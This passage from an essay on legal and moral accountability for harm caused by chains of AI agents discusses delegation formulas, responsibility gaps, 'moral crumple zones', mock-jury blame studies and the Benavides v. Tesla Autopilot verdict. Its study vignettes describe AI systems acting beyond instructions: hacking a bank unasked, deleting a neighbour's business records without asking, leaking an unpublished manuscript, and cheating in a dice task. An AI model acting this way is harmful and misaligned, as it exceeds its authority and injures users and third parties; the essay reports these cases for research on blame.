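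Sun also derives an upper limit on any one agent's weight. For this chain, the limit is 1 − (1 − 0.9)³ = 0.999, which rules out almost nothing. The proof relies on a step that would cap the first agent's weight at 0.09, but the formula gives 0.18. The limit still holds because no weight can exceed the first degree. The first version of the paper contains no experiments, but Sun plans to test the limit on 10,000 random chains. That test should find no violations, and it wouldn't reveal the error in the sum because it doesn't check the sum.

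A larger problem would remain even if the arithmetic were repaired. If the first agent passes on everything, the second degree is 1 and the first agent's weight is 0.9 × 0 = 0. A company could therefore avoid accountability by having its agent delegate everything to another company's agent. Under agency law, by contrast, a manager who appoints a subagent remains accountable, and a liability firebreak would have the same effect.

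The formula also assumes that accountability can be divided into shares. Courts sometimes hold each of two parties responsible for the whole loss, as Wilner did with the two law firms. Colorado's rule divides responsibility by fault, but Sun's weights measure only how much control each agent kept. Two agents with the same degrees get the same weight even if one checked its work thoroughly and the other didn't check at all.

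### Properly authorised and still wrong

Tokens and mandates have a similar limitation. De Valois-Franklin and Bogdan point out that an agent can have valid authority and make a valid payment to an honest seller who delivers exactly what it ordered, and the user can still lose out because the agent ordered the wrong thing. They mention a travel agent that books non-refundable flights for the wrong week. Every signature in that chain could be genuine, since the signatures would show only that the agent had permission to book flights, not that the flights were suitable.

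A perfect record of the Lacey brief would likewise have shown who drafted and approved each part, and that they had the authority to do so, but not whether anyone had looked up the citations, unless the lawyers had also been required to record each check. Even then, a signed statement that someone had checked a citation would not prove that they had read the case properly.

Tomašev and colleagues partly answer this objection. They want agents to delegate a task only if someone can verify the result, and otherwise to keep splitting it into smaller parts until someone can. This works well for code that has to pass a test, but less well for a diagnosis or a legal argument, where judging the result can take as much skill as producing it, and the parts may all pass while the whole is wrong. They also propose reputations based on past work, which would give evidence of competence, but they note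 that an agent could build a good one by accepting only easy jobs.

De Valois-Franklin and Bogdan's company proposes an independent system that decides whether an agent met its obligation before payment becomes final. Several checkers, some of them human, would examine the evidence and state what they relied on. The system would release a significant payment only if the evidence met a minimum standard the parties had agreed beforehand. This could catch flights booked for the wrong week if the user had specified the right one. But if she had said only "the week of the conference" and the agent had recorded the wrong dates at the start, the checkers might find excellent evidence that the booking met the obligation as recorded.

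## Whom people blame when a chain causes harm

Sun's formula calculates how to divide accountability, but in practice people decide who was at fault, as jurors, customers or readers of the news. Two older ideas suggest what they might conclude. The philosopher Andreas Matthias argued in *The Responsibility Gap* (2004) that it is fair to hold someone responsible for a machine only if they can control it and foresee what it will do. The maker and the operator of a machine that keeps learning may be able to do neither, so there may be nobody it is fair to blame.

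In *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019), Madeleine Clare Elish thinks people often blame the nearest human operator for harm caused by a system that the operator barely controlled. Elish calls the operator a "moral crumple zone" because taking the blame protects the system's reputation, much as a car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash and protects the people inside.

Matthias and Elish could both be right, because he asks whom it is fair to blame and she asks whom people actually blame. If so, operators would be taking blame that nobody deserves. Experiments can test Elish's idea directly. They can also show whether ordinary people see a responsibility gap, but not whether one exists, because people may blame someone unfairly.

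### An AI that hacks a bank

In *Human Attribution of Causality to AI Across Agency, Misuse, and Misalignment*, María Victoria Carro and David Lagnado report five vignette studies with British and American participants. All five use versions of a story in which an AI system hacks hundreds of accounts at a fictional bank after an exchange with a user called Henry Brown. Participants rated from 0 to 100 how much each party was to blame, how much it had caused the loss, and how well it could have foreseen the loss. They rated each party separately, so blaming the AI more didn't require blaming Brown less.

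In the first study, Brown asked the AI to "generate money quickly" and it decided by itself to hack the bank. The 50 participants rated the AI's blame at 78 on average and Brown's at 45. The second study compared this request with an explicit order to break into the bank. In the third, the AI gave the instruction and Brown did the hacking.

| Instruction | Who gave it | Who hacked the bank | Blame for giving it | Blame for hacking |
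|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hack the bank | Brown | AI | 87 | 47 |
| Hack the bank | AI | Brown | 57 | 87 |
| Make money quickly | Brown | AI | 50 | 74 |
| Make money quickly | AI | Brown | 26 | 94 |

Brown got 37 points less blame for a vague request than for an explicit order. This suggests that principals who give a machine a goal instead of spelling out a lie may look better to others as well as to themselves. But the cases differ, because readers had no reason to think Brown secretly wanted a crime.

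People also judged a human 20 to 40 points more harshly than an AI in the same position. Carro and Lagnado think this is because people see an AI as less free to refuse. That would fit the dice experiment, where human delegates refused to cheat far more often than GPT-4 did.

Another version of the story comes closest to a moral crumple zone. Brown told the AI only that he wanted funds for a political campaign, and the AI decided for itself to seek money and influence. People still gave Brown an average blame score of 49, almost the same as when he had asked for money. But they gave the AI 73, so they did not protect the system at his expense. Brown's scores also varied widely, with a standard deviation of 35 points, so the average doesn't mean that most people thought he deserved about half of the maximum blame.

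### More parties, less blame for the user

The fourth study added the AI's developer to the story. In the version where Brown only asked for money, the developer had not done enough security testing before release. Brown had also gone shopping and left the AI unsupervised, although the developer expected users to watch it. Participants gave the developer 82 for blame, the AI 68 and Brown 36. In the second study, which had no developer, participants gave the AI 74 and Brown 50. Brown's score fell significantly even though he had an extra fault in the new story. The AI's score did not fall significantly.

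One possible reason is that a careless developer made Brown seem less important. Participants rated the chance that the loss would have happened without him at 57 out of 100, up from 41. They may have thought that another user would eventually have set off the same disaster. But participants still blamed Brown most when he had ordered the hacking, even though the developer in that version had discovered in testing that the AI could suggest ways to attack banks and had released it anyway. They gave Brown 88 for blame, the developer 78 and the AI 49, although they thought the loss was much more likely to have happened without Brown than when the story had no developer.

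Carro and Lagnado treat these results as evidence against the responsibility gap, because people readily blamed a human or a company even when the AI had chosen the crime. The results show that people blame parties beyond the nearest user. But the developer had either skipped proper tests or ignored their results, so Matthias could agree that it deserved blame. The problem he describes arises when everyone has taken reasonable care and the machine still does harm, and none of the five studies included a careful developer.

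The fifth study changed only how the story described the AI, which was now split into a language model that planned the hacking and an "agentic tool" that carried it out. When Brown had asked only for money, his average scores were 25 for causing the loss and 28 for blame, compared with 51 and 50 in the second study. The tool scored 79 for blame and the language model 70. When Brown had ordered the hacking, splitting the AI made no significant difference to his scores.

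This matters for long chains because anyone can describe an orchestrator and its subagents as one system or as many. A user who gives a vague instruction has done the same thing either way. If people blame her less with each component they hear about, her accountability weakens as the chain grows, and the blame shifts to software that can't compensate anyone. A defendant's lawyer would then have reason to describe the system as many agents, and the victim's lawyer would have reason to describe it as a single AI. Carro and Lagnado suggest that participants spread responsibility across the components, but they tested only two, so it's unclear whether adding more would reduce the user's blame further.

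The size of both effects is uncertain too. The researchers compared each new group with people from the second study instead of assigning everyone at random, and the later participants were about eight years older on average. In the second study's story, Brown also explained that he wanted the money for his political campaign, which may have made him look worse. The fourth and fifth studies left this out.

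The first study also left it out, so that study is a fairer comparison, though a small one. Brown scored 42 for causing the loss and 45 for blame in that study. Relative to those scores, splitting the AI lowered each by about 17 points, while adding the developer lowered causation by only 4 and blame by 9. Even in the researchers' own comparison, Brown's scores for blame and causation did not fall significantly more than the AI's when the developer was added. The evidence that extra components reduce a user's blame is therefore better than the evidence that a careless developer does.

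### When jurors cannot blame the AI

A victim gains little from hearing that an AI was at fault, because she can't sue it. Nguyen and colleagues wanted to know where people put that blame when the AI is no longer an option. In an experiment published in November 2026, they had 199 Americans act as mock jurors. Each judged two of four invented cases, and in every case the victim lost $100,000:

- *Fake kidnapping*: a fan made recordings of an influencer's voice, one of them with AI, and shared them online. A scammer used one to convince her husband that she had been kidnapped.
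- *Weight-loss plan*: a man with a kidney condition ignored an AI's warning to see a doctor, followed a friend's advice to fast, and ended up in hospital.
- *Leaked manuscript*: an editor uploaded an author's unpublished novel to an AI, which later reproduced parts of it for other users.
- *Data loss*: a restaurant owner asked an AI to fix his website, and it deleted his neighbour's business records from a server they shared.

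Participants first learned a simplified legal test of fault. A party was at fault if it had been careless, the harm would probably not have happened without that carelessness, and that kind of harm was foreseeable. They then divided 100 per cent of the fault among the victim, the user, the company that had built and deployed the AI, and the AI itself. Afterwards they learned that an AI is not a legal person and can't bear fault, and divided the fault again among the other three.

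In the first round, 36 per cent of participants assigned the AI some fault in at least one case, most often in the manuscript and data-loss cases, where its actions had contributed to the harm. One participant assigned 65 per cent of the fault to the AI for deleting the records without asking, and none to the company. Participants who saw more of a mind in the AI systems they used every day were hardly more likely to blame the AI in these cases.

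Participants blamed the AI far less often than the bank story might suggest. The likely reasons are that these participants had learned a legal definition, the shares had to add up to 100, and none of these AI systems had committed a robbery.

Nguyen and colleagues call it "blame leakage" when the AI's share of the blame moves to the user or the victim instead of the company. This shift is hard to measure. For example, three participants divided the blame in the manuscript case identically in the first round, giving 10 per cent to the author, 40 to the company, 35 to the editor and 15 to the AI, but their second answers differed.

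| Participant | Author (victim) | Company | Editor (user) |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 10% | 55% | 35% |
| Second | 12% | 47% | 41% |
| Third | 25% | 30% | 45% |

The first participant gave the AI's whole share of the blame to the company, so none leaked. The second scaled the other three shares up to total 100, keeping their proportions the same. This means 8 points leaked if the company should take on all of its AI's blame, but none did if each party's share should grow in proportion. The third blamed the author and the editor more than before and the company less, which is leakage by either standard.

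Blame leaked in 71 of the 97 answers that had blamed the AI (73 per cent) by the stricter standard, and in 26 of 95 (27 per cent) by the proportional standard. The second count excludes two answers that had given the AI all the fault, which left no proportions to preserve. The range is wide because the two standards differ on what the company owes, so a larger sample wouldn't narrow it.

Employment law supports the stricter standard. When an employee causes harm at work, the employer normally takes on the employee's whole share of the fault. In a Pennsylvania case that Nguyen and colleagues cite, a jury put 19 per cent on an employee and 45 per cent on the employer. The court added the two, and the total of 64 per cent was high enough to make the employer liable for all the damages. In support of the proportional standard, Nguyen and colleagues point out that US courts usually divide a bankrupt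 wrongdoer's share proportionally. But a bankrupt wrongdoer may have no connection with the other defendants, whereas the company built the AI and profits from it, so the AI seems closer to an employee.

The lower figure, 27 per cent, is a better guide to whether people actively redirect blame, since someone who scales up the remaining shares may only be making the numbers add up. Even that figure may be too high, because people who divide fault twice may change their minds for other reasons, and no comparison group repeated the task with the AI still on the list.

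Blame that leaks to users fits Elish's idea of a moral crumple zone, in which blame falls on an operator who had some control over the system. But by the stricter standard, some or all of the leaked blame went to the victim in 40 of the 71 answers, and most of these victims had not used the AI at all.

### What leaked blame costs the victim

Suppose a court adopts the third participant's division instead of the first's. Many US states reduce a victim's compensation by his own share of the fault, so the author could recover at most $75,000 instead of $90,000. If each defendant pays only its own share and the editor has no money, the author gets $30,000 from the company instead of $55,000.

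Nguyen and colleagues propose joint and several liability for companies and users who deploy or use generative AI without reasonable care and together cause a harm that can't be divided between them. The author could then collect the whole $75,000 from the company. This is the opposite of Colorado's rule for discrimination claims, but the proposal has precedents. Nevada and Oregon generally make each negligent defendant pay only its own share, but allow joint liability for spills of hazardous substances. The EU's new product liability directive also allows joint and several liability, and covers software that reaches the market from 9 December 2026.

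The proposed rule would not restore the $15,000 the author lost because the juror blamed him more. In 23 of the 97 answers, blame shifted only to the victim, and the rule would not reverse that. It also would not help a victim if the jury found the company free of fault. It could make a company with 1 per cent of the fault pay nearly all the damages. Nguyen and colleagues acknowledge that this could burden small developers, but think it worthwhile because it would give companies more reason to prevent harm and insure against it.

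Another worry is that jurors who know about such a rule will invent fault in a rich company to get the victim paid. The last part of the experiment tested this with four threshold rules. Two of them give the victim nothing, one if the victim has any fault and the other if the victim has at least half of it. The other two make a company liable for the full compensation, one if it has any fault and the other only if it has at least 51 per cent. Participants learned one of these rules, or rules without thresholds, and divided the fault a third time while a calculator showed who would pay what.

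Few answers moved across a threshold. This happened in 10 of 258 answers from people who had learned a threshold rule, compared with 3 of 131 from the others. No single rule had a significant effect, but together the four rules raised the share of answers on the victim's side of the threshold by 3.9 percentage points (95 per cent confidence interval 0.3 to 7.6).

Some of the changes look deliberate. One participant reduced the victim's fault from 50 to 49 per cent, just enough for him to be paid, and otherwise repeated the same explanation. Another raised the company's share from 10 to 51 per cent after assuming that the company had led the user to believe the data would be safe, a detail that was not in the story. None of the participants who explained such a change mentioned the rule or the money.

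This is only modestly reassuring. Participants didn't know whether the user could pay, so they had less reason to shift fault to the company than a juror who suspects the user can't. Many answers also started too far from a threshold to be a good test. For the rule that gives nothing to a victim who is even slightly at fault, only 23 per cent of answers started within the range the researchers had chosen in advance.

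Thresholds may be a problem even if nobody manipulates them, because they can make a victim's whole compensation depend on a single point. People seem to have a reasonable idea of who deserves more blame, but only a rough idea of how much. In the second round, a party that participants thought both should and could have prevented the harm usually got at least as much fault as a party that met only one of those conditions, or neither. Participants' shares followed this kind of ranking in 84 per cent of comparisons, against 58 per cent when the researchers shuffled the shares at random. But when participants gave the same answers about two parties, the parties' shares were within 10 points of each other only 37 per cent of the time.

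People may also distinguish who is at fault from who should pay. Lima and colleagues (2023), cited by Nguyen and colleagues, found that people held both developers and users responsible when machines caused harm, but expected developers to pay more.

### Benavides v. Tesla

Blame leakage is hard to observe in real trials because no verdict form lists the AI as a party. A jury that thinks a system performed badly must assign fault to its maker, its user or the victim. *Benavides v. Tesla* is one of the few cases in which an American jury has divided fault for a death between a driver and the maker of his car's automation.

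Tesla's Autopilot can steer a car and control its speed but requires the driver to stay alert. In April 2019, George McGee was using it in Key Largo, Florida, when he dropped his phone. Insurance Journal reports that he bent to look for it and drove through an intersection at about 62 miles an hour. Naibel Benavides Leon, who was 22, and her boyfriend, Dillon Angulo, were standing beside a parked SUV when the car hit it. The crash killed Benavides Leon and severely injured Angulo.

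In August 2025 a jury in Miami found McGee 67 per cent responsible and Tesla 33 per cent (Marquette University Law School, *Jury Awards $242 Million in First Verdict Against Tesla*, 2025). Tesla owes $19.5 million to Benavides's estate and $23.1 million to Angulo, which together are its third of about $129 million in compensation, plus $200 million in punitive damages (Claims Journal, *Judge Upholds $243M Verdict Against Tesla Over Fatal Autopilot Crash*, 2026). McGee had already settled with the estate and Angulo, and Tesla had reportedly rejected an offer to settle for $60 million (Autoblog, *Tesla Fails to Overturn $243 Million Verdict in Fatal Autopilot Crash*).

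The plaintiffs argued that Tesla should have stopped drivers from using Autopilot on roads like that one, used a camera to check that they were paying attention, and made the car brake for hazards outside its lane. Tesla (2025) maintained after the trial that McGee alone caused the injuries. In the *Brief of the Chamber of Commerce of the United States of America* (2026), business groups supporting the company add that McGee was overriding the car's safety features by pressing the accelerator, and that no car sold in 2019 would have prevented the crash.

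Before the trial, the court had mentioned a 2016 Tesla commercial. Marquette University Law School's *Tesla to Face Jury Trial over Autopilot Defects* quotes the commercial's message that the person in the driver's seat "is only there for legal reasons". That describes a moral crumple zone very well, but McGee doesn't fit the description well because he had his foot on the accelerator and had chosen to look for his phone. The jury gave him most of the fault, which seems reasonable, but still held Tesla partly responsible. The percentages don't show whether the jurors blamed Tesla for everything they disliked about Autopilot or put some of that blame on McGee.

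The verdict may not stand. In February 2026 Judge Beth Bloom refused to overturn it, finding that the evidence more than supported it, but Tesla appealed. Electrek's *Florida AG asks court to erase Tesla’s $243M Autopilot crash verdict* reports that the attorneys general of Florida, Alabama and Georgia asked the appeals court in July to throw out the verdict or, failing that, to cut the punitive damages to three times the compensation. That would reduce the punitive damages to about $128 million. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce's case page, *Benavides v. Tesla Inc* (2026), lists the appeal as pending.

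Other juries may also disagree. Nayak (2023) reported in *Tesla convinces jury its Autopilot wasn't at fault* that Tesla had won the first trial over a death blamed on Autopilot. The Benavides verdict shows that a jury can blame the company even when the driver was careless, but not how often juries will.

### Why experiments on automated cars disagree

Psychologists have studied blame for car crashes longer than blame for AI agents, with conflicting results. Awad and colleagues (2020) asked about cars that a human and a machine drive together. When only one of them made a mistake, people blamed that one more, whether it was the human or the machine. When both made mistakes, people blamed the machine less. The Benavides verdict fits this pattern if the jury thought that both McGee and Autopilot had failed. But Franklin, Awad and Lagnado (2021) found that people blamed automated drivers more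 than human ones in difficult situations on the road.

The two findings are compatible because they involve different comparisons. Someone could blame a human more than the car that shares the driving with him, and still judge a fully automated car more harshly than a human driving alone. The second finding is harder to reconcile with the bank studies, where a human got more blame than an AI for the same act. The reason may be that hacking a bank is a crime, while a crash is usually an accident. People may blame a human thief more because they think he knows better, and an automated car more because they expect it to drive better than a human.

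Results in other fields are just as mixed. Carro and Lagnado cite research in which people gave AI more of the responsibility in everyday collaboration and, in health care, blamed it about as much as humans. They also cite a study by Stuart and Kneer (2021) as showing that people blamed a robot less than a human or a corporation for the same decision, but Nguyen and colleagues describe what appears to be the same study as finding relatively similar blame for all three. Small details can also matter. In one case, mock jurors judged a radiologist more harshly because an AI had found the bleed she missed. An average from one invented case is therefore a poor guide to another, although comparisons between versions of the same story are more reliable.

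Like the mock jurors in the radiology studies, these participants judged alone, and nobody's money depended on their answers. All of Nguyen and colleagues' participants had university degrees, and 94 of the 312 people who opened the survey did not finish it. Those who did were probably more patient with legal definitions than average jurors. A real jury's deliberation might also correct some careless judgments.

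Perhaps the most important difference is that a vignette states as fact who did what, while in a real chain of agents the parties may dispute it and the logs may be incomplete. Jurors who can't follow the chain might blame the nearest person they can identify, which would make moral crumple zones more common in court than in experiments. Jurors might instead blame the company for failing to keep a record that could have settled the dispute.
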